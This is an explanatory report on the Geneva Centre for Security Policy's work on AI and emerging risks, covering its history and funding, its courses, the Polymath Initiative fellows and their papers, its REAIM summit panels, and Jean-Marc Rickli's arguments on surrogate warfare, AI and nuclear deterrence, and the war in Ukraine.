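# The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's work on artificial intelligence and emerging risks

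## The centre, its risk specialists and its courses

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) is an international foundation that trains officials, diplomats and military officers, hosts discreet talks between experts from rival countries, and publishes research on international security. Switzerland set it up in 1995 and still pays for most of it. Its Global and Emerging Risks cluster studies how new technologies, including artificial intelligence, affect international security. Jean-Marc Rickli, a scholar of international relations, heads the cluster. Several other GCSP teams also work on AI. The centre publishes its experts' work with a disclaimer that the views are their own and do not necessarily reflect GCSP's. Rickli's arguments are therefore not positions of Switzerland or positions agreed by the foundation's member states.

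### From a summit to a foundation

In November 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met near Geneva to discuss the nuclear arms race. According to GCSP's *30th Anniversary Catalogue* (2025), the summit exposed a shortage of expertise in international security, in Switzerland and elsewhere. The Swiss government responded with SIPOLEX, a nine-month course that brought officials from Switzerland and abroad together with experts. Ten years later Adolf Ogi, the Swiss defence minister, initiated a foundation to extend the course's reach, and eleven states agreed to nominate representatives to its council, as GCSP recounts in its report for 2023. In 1996 Switzerland joined the Partnership for Peace, NATO's programme of cooperation with countries outside the alliance. The centre became a Swiss contribution to the programme, one that a neutral country could make without taking on any military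 commitment because it was a school.

The council has since grown to 55 member states plus the Canton of Geneva, according to GCSP's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The figure of 54, which is still used, dates from 2023, the year before Kuwait joined. Members include the United States, China, India, Pakistan, Ukraine and Belarus. Most send their ambassador in Geneva. The council meets once a year to approve the accounts and the overall strategy, and its influence beyond that seems slight. The Swiss foreign ministry commissioned a review, *External Evaluation of the Geneva Centres, Switzerland 2024-2027* (Bolger, Chounet-Cambas and Watkins, 2026), which found that members short of time and staff gave the centre limited support.

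GCSP is one of three "Geneva centres"; the other two deal with mine clearance and with the governance of armed forces and police. The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) gives all three strategic guidance and chairs the government committee that steers Swiss dealings with them (FDFA, *The Geneva centres*). Parliament approves their funding for four years at a time. For 2024 to 2027, the government asked for CHF 130 million for the three together (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council requests continued support for the three Geneva centres*, 2022). Parliament granted CHF 129.7 million, and the lower house backed the proposal by 156 votes to 23 (The Swiss Times, *Parliament Will Continue to Support Geneva Centers*, 2023).

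GCSP's own share of this is modest. It spent CHF 16.1 million in 2025 and budgeted CHF 17.6 million for 2026, with a staff of around 90. About a quarter of its funding comes from outside the Swiss core contribution, up from 19 per cent in 2021. Successive Swiss funding decisions have pushed the centre to find such money. Recent donors include the Chinese, American, British and Japanese governments, the Saudi foreign ministry, the European Union and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Bolger and colleagues report a risk that new donors may try to influence the centre's agenda and so damage its reputation for neutrality.

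GCSP and its outside evaluators give different figures for how many people the centre teaches. GCSP reports 1,960 participants from more than 130 countries in 85 seminars and workshops in 2025, an increase of almost half from the 1,330 course participants of 117 nationalities it reported in 99 activities in 2023. The evaluators count 986 participants in 2025, down 9 per cent from 1,085 in 2023. The two series probably cover different things (the evaluators list 72 courses for 2025, and workshops may account for some of the rest), but neither document reconciles them, so it is unclear whether the centre's teaching is expanding.

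### Rickli and the risk cluster

GCSP divides its subject matter among small thematic teams called clusters. The Global and Emerging Risks cluster belongs to the "Anticipating Emerging Challenges" group, alongside clusters for cyber security, human security and strategic foresight. Much of its work is explaining its subject publicly. In 2025 it gave more than 50 presentations and more than 50 press interviews, to audiences ranging from the European Commission to a nuclear deterrence conference in Pakistan. It also advises the chief of the Swiss Armed Forces on digitalisation and runs the Polymath Initiative, a fellowship that brings working scientists into security policy.

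Rickli took a doctorate in international relations at Oxford, then taught as an assistant professor in the defence studies department of King's College London and at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi. Most of GCSP's biography, *Dr Jean-Marc Rickli*, covers his outside posts. He co-chairs the working group on emerging security challenges of the Partnership for Peace Consortium (PfPC), a network of defence academies and security institutes. For the World Economic Forum, he helps curate the international security map on its Strategic Intelligence platform, an online guide to policy topics. He is also a senior adviser to the AI Initiative of the Future Society, a think tank, and holds affiliations with research firms in Washington and Abu Dhabi. These posts give him an audience among officials and executives but no say in government decisions.

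The same is true of his seat at the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, where he represents GCSP. An autonomous weapons system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and booby traps. Its members are states, which decide by consensus, so a single determined objector can block a text. Research institutes can attend and speak but have no part in the decision. The group can only make recommendations. For a new protocol to bind a state, the treaty's parties would have to adopt it and that state would have to accept it. In 2023, states gave the group a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument, deliberately leaving open whether it should be binding.

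REAIM, the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, has a much broader scope than the UN group. It covers any military use of AI, including logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support as well as weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea started the series, and governments have met in The Hague (2023), Seoul (2024) and A Coruña (2026). Each summit ends with a political document that governments may choose to endorse. The document creates no legal duties or inspections, so REAIM can require much less of governments than the UN group can. Both forums appeal to a body like GCSP because their diplomats need someone to explain the technology. The centre also works in Geneva, where the UN group meets.

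### AI work outside the cluster

Nayef Al-Rodhan was writing about technology and geopolitics at the centre well before the current interest in AI. Gerard Stoudmann, GCSP's director from 2002 to 2006, says their meeting led to what became the Geopolitics and Global Futures Department, which Al-Rodhan directs. Al-Rodhan also heads the Transformative Technologies cluster, which covers topics including AI, quantum computing, brain-computer interfaces, hypersonic missiles and neuromorphic chips (processors that imitate the structure of the brain). He approaches them as a philosopher, through ethics and human nature. These topics overlap considerably with Rickli's, and the boundary between the two clusters is hard to see from the outside.

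The arms control team works closer to negotiations. In 2025 it contributed research and advice on military AI and held a roundtable with the engineer Mary Cummings on lessons from self-driving cars for AI in weapons. The lawyers of the Security and Law cluster study how existing rules apply. One of their papers, by Tobias Vestner, draws lessons for reviewing AI systems from states' legal reviews of cyber weapons; another examines how AI affects the law of targeting. The cyber team briefs executives on AI governance and worked with the consultancy Deloitte on AI-enabled offensive activity. It also runs a competition with the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, in which student-style teams respond to a simulated cyber crisis; 27 teams from 16 countries entered in 2025.

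Counter-terrorism raises a different problem, because the state's own use of AI can threaten rights. GCSP held an expert workshop on the subject with the Swiss foreign ministry and the executive directorate of the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee, the office that helps the Security Council monitor how states carry out its counter-terrorism resolutions. Participants used the rule of law and human rights as a framework to assess the legal, ethical and operational aspects of using AI for counter-terrorism. GCSP lists the workshop among its 2025 research activities but gives no findings from it.

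### What the centre teaches about technology

None of the courses that GCSP describes in its annual report deals with AI alone. The closest is Al-Rodhan's short online course, open to anyone who applies and pays. GCSP's *Transformative Technologies and Security 2025* sets out a two-day programme, on 30 and 31 October, with seven and a half hours of live sessions and a morning of independent study. The programme covered AI, autonomous weapons, big data, virtual reality and biotechnology, with an emphasis on ethics and the future of warfare. None of the six speakers came from Rickli's cluster, and five came from outside the centre, including Mauro Gilli, who researches military technology at ETH Zurich, Neil Renic, an ethicist at the University of New South Wales, and Markus Schmidt of the Vienna firm Biofaction.

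The standard fee was CHF 500, with discounts of 15 per cent for early applicants and 20 per cent for alumni. Participants who completed every module received a certificate. The course was for government and intelligence officials, defence planners, company staff, NGO workers and journalists, and required no technical background.

The fee for the next edition, *Transformative Technologies and Security 2026*, stayed the same, and the audience barely changed. GCSP says the course will include more work with future scenarios and moral dilemmas, and will cover human enhancement alongside AI and autonomous systems. Participants are meant to learn to "decode" how technologies reshape geopolitics, work through questions of responsibility, bias and surveillance, and anticipate policy disputes. With seven or eight hours for half a dozen technologies, the course is an orientation for generalists. An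 official could learn which questions to ask an AI developer, but hardly enough to judge the answers.

The cyber course is longer and more expensive. GCSP's *Cyber Security in the Context of International Security 2026* describes a week of virtual workshops and self-paced study, taught by practitioners from Switzerland, Sweden, Ukraine, Finland, Estonia and the United States. Participants trace a ransomware attack from first access to final damage, run a crisis exercise, and write a policy brief about a problem in their own organisation. The course costs CHF 3,200, or CHF 2,500 for government and police and CHF 1,900 for academics and NGOs. It doesn't require computer science either. Its stated objectives don't mention AI, which is surprising in 2026, when AI systems find and exploit software flaws, though the faculty may well cover it anyway.

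The centre's three long courses cover technology as one theme among many. The New Issues in Security Course began in 2001 to cover threats beyond the traditional military ones. In 2025 it had 24 participants from 23 countries and 63 visiting experts. GCSP describes that edition in terms of human security, foresight and the links between threats, and mentions no separate technology module. The European Security Course lists new technologies, along with migration and terrorism, among the problems that cross regional borders. The Leadership in International Security Course, which developed from the original Swiss training course, lasts eight months and can count towards a master's degree at the University of Geneva.

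Customised courses, which GCSP designs with a paying client rather than selling openly, make up over 60 per cent of the portfolio, according to GCSP's *Executive Education*. Evaluators counted 46 customised courses out of 72 in 2025, or 64 per cent. The centre had aimed for half by 2027. These courses bring in more revenue than open ones and can take place in Geneva, in the client's country, online or in a mixture. Clients in 2025 included the German armed forces, the World Health Organization's outbreak response network and Gulf diplomatic services. They mostly wanted courses on leadership, crisis management and diplomacy. When AI came up, it was often as a teaching aid, as in the crisis management team's AI-enabled simulations. How much the centre teaches about AI therefore depends a good deal on what its clients order.

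### What outside evaluators found

Swiss authorities commission a review of the three Geneva centres every few years. *External Evaluation of the Geneva Centres, GCSP, GICHD and DCAF* (Procofieff, Matveeva and von Blarer, 2014) covered 2010 to 2013, and Universalia's *External evaluation of the Geneva Centres* followed in 2018. Keen, Bolger and colleagues wrote the third, *External Evaluation of the Geneva Centres, Switzerland* (2022), for the British consultancy IOD PARC. IOD PARC also produced the June 2026 review. All three of its authors had worked on the 2022 review, so they were partly checking whether GCSP had followed their own advice. They judged that GCSP had carried out four of eleven recommendations, made progress on six and left one undone.

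The 2026 evaluation is positive about GCSP's teaching. Participants scored courses between 4.5 and 4.9 out of 5, and interviewees praised the practical content and the mix of nationalities. These findings measure satisfaction, however, and the evaluators acknowledge that GCSP cannot show what people do with their training afterwards. The centre counts events and publications but rarely follows up. The evaluators' own survey is also weak evidence, since 50 of the 83 responses about GCSP came from inside the centre. Their best evidence of lasting effect is that European Commission staff have used crisis management procedures from a GCSP programme almost daily for five years. They offer nothing comparable for the technology courses. They also report that fewer participants now come from Western countries, and that a lack of academic accreditation beyond the centre's existing university partnerships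 holds back the open courses.

Swiss funding for the centres has stayed at the same nominal level since 2016, so inflation has steadily reduced its value, and a cut is due in 2027. Bolger and colleagues see little left to save except rent, and recommend that the Swiss government pay more. GCSP's strategy dates from 2022, before the rapid spread of AI in warfare, and its activities have become so varied that even staff struggle to summarise them. In return for more money, the evaluators want the centre to pick a few themes where it has a real advantage, and they name emerging technology and crisis management as candidates. They give migration management, a recent addition, as an example of what to drop.

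## The Polymath Initiative: scientists in security policy

Officials who take GCSP's technology courses still need someone to tell them whether a technical claim is true. The centre tries to supply such people through the Polymath Initiative, which Rickli founded. The initiative attaches working scientists and engineers to the centre for two years, so that they learn how security policy works and can explain their own fields to policymakers.

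GCSP uses the term "silo thinking" for scientists developing technologies without considering policy, and officials writing policies that are out of touch with the technology. According to its *What is the Polymath Initiative?*, this leads to failures of governance because nobody anticipates what a new technology will do to society. The proposed remedy is "translators", people who can talk to both communities. Translators can reduce ignorance, but they can't do much about failures caused by conflicting interests. A government may understand autonomous weapons well and still refuse to restrict them because it wants to have them.

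### How the fellowship works

GCSP dates the launch of the Polymath Initiative to May 2021. It introduced the first fellows at an online event on 7 December 2021, which GCSP's *Webinar "The Good, the Bad and The Ugly"* (2021) also describes as the launch. The centre probably spent the months in between recruiting. At the event, each fellow explained how their field could help people and how it could be misused. For example, brain stimulation relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, but regulators pay little attention to neurotechnology sold directly to consumers. AI can improve medical diagnosis, but attackers can also download open-source models.

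In their first year, fellows attend and contribute to GCSP's courses, workshops and events. In their second, they can also write for its publications. Candidates need deep technical expertise and a willingness to share it with non-specialists, but no background in security. GCSP hopes that fellows will also persuade their scientific colleagues to think about misuse. Fellows keep their jobs at universities or companies, so the fellowship costs the centre much less than hiring a scientist would.

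The first group, from 2021 to 2023, had one fellow in each of three fields. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covered synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. He is best known for inventing a form of gene drive, a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population. Sandra Scott-Hayward, an engineer at Queen's University Belfast, covered AI. Ricardo Chavarriaga covered neurotechnology, devices that record or alter brain activity. He heads the Swiss office of CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories. Their successors from 2023 to 2025 were Barry O'Sullivan, a computer scientist at University College Cork; Kate Adamala, who builds synthetic cells at the University of Minnesota; and Renaud Jolivet, a professor of neural engineering at Maastricht University.

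The centre added cybersecurity as a fourth field for 2025 to 2027. The cybersecurity fellow is Fred Heiding, a computer security researcher at the Harvard Kennedy School (GCSP's *Experts*). The AI fellow, Nicole Nichols, works on machine learning security at the American company Palo Alto Networks and is the first fellow from a technology company. The neurotechnology fellow is Katherine Bassil of University Medical Center Utrecht, a neuroscientist who moved into ethics and founded a platform to educate the public about it (GCSP's *Dr Katherine Bassil*). The list of 2025 fellows in GCSP's *Former Fellows* shows no synthetic biology fellow after Adamala.

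Bassil and Esvelt were both already translators when they arrived. Esvelt and his colleagues had described gene drives publicly and called for safeguards before they tested the technology, as GCSP's *Dr Kevin M. Esvelt* recounts. Choosing people like this makes sense because they need less training and do the job well. But it also makes the initiative's effect harder to see, because the fellows who speak up most would probably have done so anyway.

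The initiative, which GCSP calls a "flagship component" of its wider fellowship scheme, is tiny. Only five of the scheme's 181 fellows in 2025 were Polymaths, even though two groups overlapped that year. Most of the others were diplomats, officials and academics with a looser connection to the centre. Together, the 181 fellows contributed to about 12 publications and 159 media appearances, and met at some 35 briefings. For a scientist who wants to learn how diplomats think, the informal meetings may be more useful than the publications.

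### Who pays, and why

The Didier and Martine Primat Foundation, a Swiss charity that supports education about the global problems people cause, paid for the first three positions. Emerging technology falls within the foundation's broad interests but is not central to them.

The second funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, has a narrower purpose, which is to reduce risks that could kill very large numbers of people or permanently damage humanity's prospects. It supports two of the positions for 2025 to 2027. The fund belonged to EA Funds, the grant-making arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. The grant for the positions appears to have been $120,000, made in April 2024. If it covers both positions for the full two years, it comes to $30,000 a year for each, which is too little to employ a senior scientist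 but enough for travel, events and some of the centre's staff time. The grant is still large for this fund, which made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million from 2017 onwards, or a little over $40,000 on average.

The fund probably paid for a fellowship in Geneva because it could help prevent a catastrophe. Governments decide whether to regulate dangerous biological research or military AI, but few of their officials can judge the science themselves. A respected scientist with access to diplomats might change a decision at very little cost. A fellow who has learned to think about misuse might also drop a dangerous line of research or persuade colleagues to do so. Either outcome is improbable for any one fellow, but the fund accepted a low chance of success when the possible benefit was large enough.

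This source of money has now closed. The fund's managers stepped down, and EA Funds replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund in August 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*. Money already granted for the current fellows is presumably safe, but a renewal would be harder. The old fund's managers described its remit as "broadly longtermist" in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, although most of its recent grants concerned AI. The new fund will support biosecurity only where it overlaps with AI, and prefers early-stage projects. An AI or cybersecurity fellow could still qualify, but a synthetic biologist would have to work on AI as well, and neurotechnology is a poor fit.

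### What the fellows have written

GCSP lists 30 publications under the initiative, running to January 2025. Ten date from 2018 to 2020, before the fellowship existed. Rickli and his colleagues wrote most of the publications, and only seven name a fellow as an author. Eight of the 30 have AI in the title, and only three of those appeared in 2021 or later. Others cover AI as part of a larger subject, such as the war in Ukraine, so counting titles somewhat understates its place on the list. Scott-Hayward's paper is the only one by a fellow with AI as its main subject, and the list contains nothing by O'Sullivan, the second AI fellow. The fellows' papers on the list deal more with biology and the brain than with AI.

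Scott-Hayward's "Securing AI-Based Security Systems", published in June 2022 in GCSP's series of short, example-based analyses, describes a weakness in security software that many organisations rely on. A network monitor that uses machine learning learns from past traffic what an attack looks like, then flags anything similar. An attacker can change the timing or size of the messages, without changing what they do, until the monitor classes them as harmless. An attacker can also slip misleading examples into the training data, so that the monitor learns to treat an attack as normal. A detector can therefore score very well against old attacks but fail against an opponent who has studied it, so the useful test for an official buying one is how it performs when someone competent is trying to fool it.

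Researchers knew all this well before 2022, and Scott-Hayward already worked in network security. She would have continued the technical work without GCSP. The fellowship probably led her to write the policy paper, since engineers get little professional reward for writing one. In January 2024 she published another through the centre, on securing communications networks that run through satellites and other equipment above the ground. It is not known whether either paper changed what anyone bought or regulated.

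Esvelt's far more ambitious "Delay, Detect, Defend" (November 2022) argues that within about a decade, tens of thousands of skilled people could each be capable of starting a new pandemic alone, if scientists keep publishing the necessary knowledge and laboratory work keeps getting easier. He treats this as a proliferation problem, like the spread of nuclear weapons, except that individuals would have the capability. Threats of retaliation work badly against someone who can't be identified or doesn't care about surviving.

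To delay the danger, he wants a treaty, modelled on nuclear test bans, against experiments that establish whether a virus could cause a pandemic. He would also require laboratories to insure against catastrophic accidents and misuse, and have every company that makes DNA to order check what its customers are buying. To detect threats, including ones nobody has seen before, he proposes sequencing all the genetic material in routine samples and looking for anything that is growing exponentially. For defence, he relies mainly on equipment. Essential workers would have protective gear good enough to keep food, power and policing going, and germ-killing lamps would clean indoor air. Vaccines matter less in this plan because a fast pandemic, or several at once, could spread faster than vaccines could be deployed.

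Much of the disagreement about the plan concerns its first part. Some virologists look for dangerous viruses in nature because finding them early could give vaccine makers a head start. Esvelt thinks the danger of telling everyone which viruses to make outweighs that benefit. Sceptics can also question his estimate of how many people could make them, since practical laboratory skill is hard to learn from published instructions. A test ban would also need a way to check compliance, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. The proposals for detection and defence are easier to accept because they would help against natural outbreaks even if Esvelt's estimate is wrong.

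Esvelt would very likely have made this argument without the fellowship, since he had worried about misuse for years and had a large audience of his own. The fellowship most plausibly influenced the form the argument took, a paper about proliferation and treaties published in Geneva, where states meet to discuss the Biological Weapons Convention. GCSP followed it in October 2023 with "Securing Civilisation against Catastrophic Pandemics", which Esvelt wrote with colleagues.

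GCSP's list omits the best-known work by any fellow, "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", which Adamala and 37 other scientists published in *Science* in December 2024. Many of the molecules of life can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and living things consistently use only one. A mirror bacterium would be made from the opposite forms. The scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants. Nobody can build one yet, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. They recommended that nobody try, and that funders refuse to pay for it, unless strong evidence emerges that mirror life would be safe.

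Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself, but the *Guardian* reported that she changed course in 2023 after studying the risks in depth. Her fellowship began that year, and the initiative hopes for this kind of decision from scientists. The timing suggests a connection, but there is no other evidence for one. The 38 authors included Nobel laureates and several biosecurity specialists, and Esvelt was one of them. Adamala also had other routes into the subject. According to a biography from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, she co-chairs the security working group of an engineering biology consortium. The warning would almost certainly have appeared without GCSP, and at most the fellowship helped one important author think about the risks sooner.

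### Three panels at REAIM

The fellows have had their most direct access to governments through REAIM, the summits on military AI. Rickli's cluster has organised a session at each of the three summits, the first two jointly with the Partnership for Peace Consortium. In January 2025, Rickli and Gëzim Vllasi wrote an article on the weaponisation of new technologies from the perspective of the consortium's working group.

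The 2023 session in The Hague was about swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate with one another so that each doesn't need its own operator. The panel discussed whether swarms are feasible, how they would change warfare and how states could govern them. Swarms make it hard to have a human approve each attack, because one person can't follow the decisions of hundreds of machines.

Adamala, O'Sullivan and Jolivet spoke in Seoul in September 2024 alongside Simon Cleobury, GCSP's head of arms control, with Rickli as moderator. They discussed technological convergence, in which AI combines with fields such as neurotechnology and synthetic biology to produce effects that none has alone. Rickli's team wanted to show that a summit about AI alone would miss some of AI's risks, including new weapons of mass destruction.

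The organisers' account, *Summary Report for Breakout Session*, is most specific on biology. Predictive AI combined with new laboratory tools lowers the expertise needed to engineer a pathogen. Even a clumsy attempt could do great harm, because a pathogen can keep evolving after its release. The panellists also expected a revolution in neurotechnology, meaning devices that read and influence the brain, and warned that these devices could be hacked. They thought it too early to regulate them, which is odd because some companies already use such devices to monitor their employees' performance or emotional state. The account is vague about AI itself. It includes a remark that AI may never succeed in some areas but doesn't identify them.

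The panel suggested that states could add reviews of science and technology to existing treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention, or set up a group of scientific experts to advise on responsible use. It also said diplomats need a dedicated place to discuss these technologies, which fall between existing arms control forums because they make weapons possible without being weapons themselves. For neurotechnology, it suggested a large shared research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, to pool the cost and involve more countries in the work. The proposals are sensible and undemanding, but they are also convenient for GCSP, since the Polymath Initiative is already close to being an advisory group of scientists who talk to diplomats.

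None of the panel's proposals seems to have entered a summit text. The Seoul document, the Blueprint for Action, does call for preventing AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but it sets up none of the panel's mechanisms. The A Coruña document of 2026 is a better test, because governments had more than a year to take up such ideas. By then the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that reported in September 2025, had proposed a permanent dialogue mechanism and a central network of experts, both similar to what the panel wanted. Governments left both out. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary by Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu published by their Singapore research school, RSIS, attributes this to the cost of sustaining new institutions.

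The A Coruña session was about AI agents, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks for a user with little supervision. Heiding and Nichols spoke for the new group of fellows. The other speakers were Tobias Knappe, who coordinates the initiative, Alejandro Pazos, and Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Rickli moderated with Denise Garcia. According to SIPRI, Boulanin asked whether agents create fundamentally new problems for international security and which of them policymakers should deal with first. The session was scheduled for 40 minutes, at the same time as five others (REAIM, 2026). The opening plenary and a separate talk on lethal force were also due to cover agents, so the summit would have discussed them without GCSP, though perhaps with fewer computer security specialists present.

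The summit was a disappointment for its organisers. Of the 85 states that attended, 40 had endorsed the final document by late February, according to RSIS, compared with more than 60 for the Seoul document and more than 50 for the first summit's. The United States had endorsed both earlier documents and China had endorsed the first, but neither endorsed this one. The summit ended without a date or a host for another. Harjani and Liu think REAIM could continue, because middle powers started it and could keep it going without the superpowers. But they doubt the value of a fourth declaration and want any future summit to work on putting limits into practice.

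Part of the discussion has meanwhile moved to the United Nations. REAIM's two founding states sponsored General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, and the second called for three days of informal talks in Geneva, scheduled for June 2026. *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes this process as more formal than REAIM and more inclusive of states. Because GCSP is also in Geneva, the location benefits the centre's staff and, to a lesser extent, fellows who work in Utrecht or at Harvard.

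## Arguments about war, nuclear risk and disinformation, 2019 to 2025

Rickli was writing about machines in war well before the first REAIM summit. Between 2019 and 2025, he and his co-authors made four main arguments: states are handing the burdens of war to proxies and machines, AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, the war in Ukraine shows how much war still depends on shells and soldiers, and disinformation has become a weapon against the way people think. The Ukraine argument warns against the sort of prediction that the other three contain.

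### Surrogate warfare

In *Surrogate Warfare* (2019), Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, and Rickli define a surrogate as anyone or anything that takes over part of the burden of fighting from a patron. Their concept is wider than proxy war because it includes armed drones and cyber propaganda campaigns as well as militias.

Governments want surrogates because deaths among their own soldiers are expensive and lose them votes, and an open invasion brings sanctions and retaliation. Using a surrogate spares the patron some of these consequences and lets it deny involvement. But the denial is convincing only if the patron keeps its distance, which means losing control over the surrogate.

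Rickli and Mantellassi (2024), in *The War in Ukraine*, discuss the IT Army of Ukraine, the volunteer hackers whom a Ukrainian minister recruited in the first days of the invasion. Up to 300,000 people joined its Telegram channel, where organisers posted Russian targets, though far fewer probably took part in attacks. The hackers defaced the website of the energy company Gazprom and disrupted rail and flight bookings. Some lived outside Ukraine, and it is unclear whether a volunteer abroad who disrupts Russian military communications becomes a lawful target. Independent groups such as Anonymous also joined in, and observers feared that one might provoke an escalation Ukraine didn't want.

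If surrogates reduce the risks of using force, governments are likely to use it more readily. American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia are consistent with this, since sending troops to all three countries would have been much harder politically. But machines can also make retaliation less likely. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found a similar pattern in war games, where players retaliated less for a lost drone than for a lost crew. Drones may therefore lead to more small uses of force but fewer escalations from them, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

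The concept's breadth is also its main weakness. A militia has its own interests and can bargain with its patron or change sides, while a drone can only malfunction or be jammed. Krieg and Rickli's account of how patrons lose control therefore fits militias better than it fits most machines. AI agents are closer to militias, however, because they choose their own steps towards a goal.

Krieg and Rickli devote a chapter to Iran, which built up allied forces abroad as part of its own defence. This strategy worked for decades, but it postponed the harm to Iran without preventing it. Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, the strongest of those forces, in 2024, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran itself in June 2025.

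### AI and nuclear deterrence

A nuclear balance is stable when neither side has a reason to strike first or to build more weapons. In *The destabilizing prospects of artificial intelligence for nuclear strategy, deterrence and stability*, Rickli (2019) argues that AI could upset this balance even if no one puts AI in a weapon. His chapter appeared in a SIPRI volume when military AI was mostly image recognition.

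Part of the danger is that AI could give leaders bad advice. A leader has around 30 minutes to respond to a nuclear attack, and faster missiles could shorten that. An AI adviser could help by assessing the threat quickly, but the leader would have no time, and perhaps no way, to check its reasoning. If the system had been trained on biased data, or an enemy had fed it forged data, it could report an attack that wasn't happening. Rickli thinks this is much more likely than a machine launching missiles by itself, because states want people to make that decision.

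He also worries that AI could reveal where missile submarines are. Deterrence works because a country can still hit back after a surprise attack, and these submarines guarantee this because nobody else knows where they are. AI could find them by combining faint signals from many sensors, and underwater drones could follow them. The same methods could locate missiles on trucks. A country that expected to lose its weapons in a first strike would be tempted to use them early.

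Rickli follows Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, who argued that what adversaries believe about AI matters at least as much as what it can do. He cites Vladimir Putin's boast in 2018 that no enemy could stop Russia's fast, quiet underwater drones. Rickli wants nuclear powers to be clear and accurate about their AI, but they have little incentive to be, since exaggeration may deter an enemy and secrecy may protect a real advantage.

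The submarine argument is the easiest to dispute. United Nations University's *The Promise and Perils of Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Stability* calls the threat to submarines "very theoretical" for the foreseeable future, given the state of AI, sensors and power supplies. AI can't analyse a signal that no sensor has picked up, and seawater blocks most signals within a short distance. An attacker would also have to find every submarine at about the same time. With an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each of ten submarines, it would find all ten only about 35 per cent of the time. Even at 99 per cent each, at least one would escape about one time in ten, and one submarine can destroy many cities. But the chances might not be independent, since a breakthrough in detection would expose the whole fleet.

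Later work has mostly supported Rickli on advice and the sceptics on submarines. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2025 that AI is unlikely to end mutual deterrence, partly because states can respond with decoys, jamming and better concealment. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer focused on AI outside the nuclear forces in a June 2025 SIPRI paper. A system that recommends targets in a conventional war could speed up the fighting, or mislead a commander, until a nuclear power felt threatened. Rickli had made the general point six years earlier, but he said little about how a conventional war would escalate to that point.

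In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia on trucks and hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. The attack depended more on careful smuggling than on advanced AI, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This partial test suggests that deterrence can survive more damage than the 2019 chapter implies, but it is weak evidence about the rest of a nuclear force, because bombers parked in the open are much easier to hit than submarines.

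### Ukraine as a reality check

Rickli and Mantellassi finished their study of the war in the spring of 2024, when many commentators were announcing a revolution in warfare and others were comparing the trenches to those of 1916. They describe three attitudes to military AI. Enthusiasts expect it to transform war, deniers think it too unreliable for real fighting, and pragmatists expect more limited change. They take the pragmatic view that technology has changed how armies fight, but that ammunition, trained people and logistics still do more to decide who wins.

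Small drones mattered most among the new technologies. Ukrainian forces used them to identify an estimated 86 per cent of their targets, and the drones made it very difficult to mass troops unseen. Ukraine had almost no navy, yet it reportedly destroyed 40 per cent of Russia's naval tonnage in the Black Sea with missiles and explosive boats built partly from commercial parts.

AI was most useful for handling information. GIS Arta, a Ukrainian program, takes in reports from drones, phones and rangefinders and passes each target to the best-placed gun. It cut the time between a request for fire and a shot almost tenfold. But soldiers on the battlefield still entered much of the data by hand, and headquarters and front-line units often had different pictures of the battle.

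Other technologies did much less than forecasters had expected. Russia's cyberattacks were mostly a nuisance, partly because serious ones take so long to prepare. Its attacks on the Ukrainian power grid in 2015 and 2016 had taken 19 months and two and a half years to prepare. Hypersonic missiles were more symbolic than useful. Rickli's nuclear chapter had named them among the technologies that could shorten a leader's decision time, but a conventional war can't test that. A fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms was so poor that hardly anyone believed it.

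The best evidence for the pragmatic view is that the same technology worked well in one phase of the war and badly in another. In early 2022, Turkish TB2 drones destroyed Russian columns that lacked proper air defence. Once Russia organised its defences, the TB2 became a slow target costing millions of dollars. Ukraine had plenty of drones and good software for its 2023 offensive, but many of its new troops had only five weeks' training, and in the first two weeks it lost up to a fifth of the equipment it committed. Artillery still caused more than 70 per cent of casualties in the war.

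That last figure soon went out of date. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Their estimate covers equipment rather than casualties, but drones had clearly become a main weapon. Rickli and Mantellassi were too cautious in describing them chiefly as a way to make artillery more accurate.

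Their prediction about autonomy was half right. They expected jamming to push both armies towards drones that could find and attack targets without a pilot, and drones that steer themselves over the last stretch to the target did spread. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that such guidance could raise hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. But both sides also found a much simpler way to avoid jamming. They connected the drone to its pilot with a long optical cable, so the pilot stayed in control and no AI was needed.

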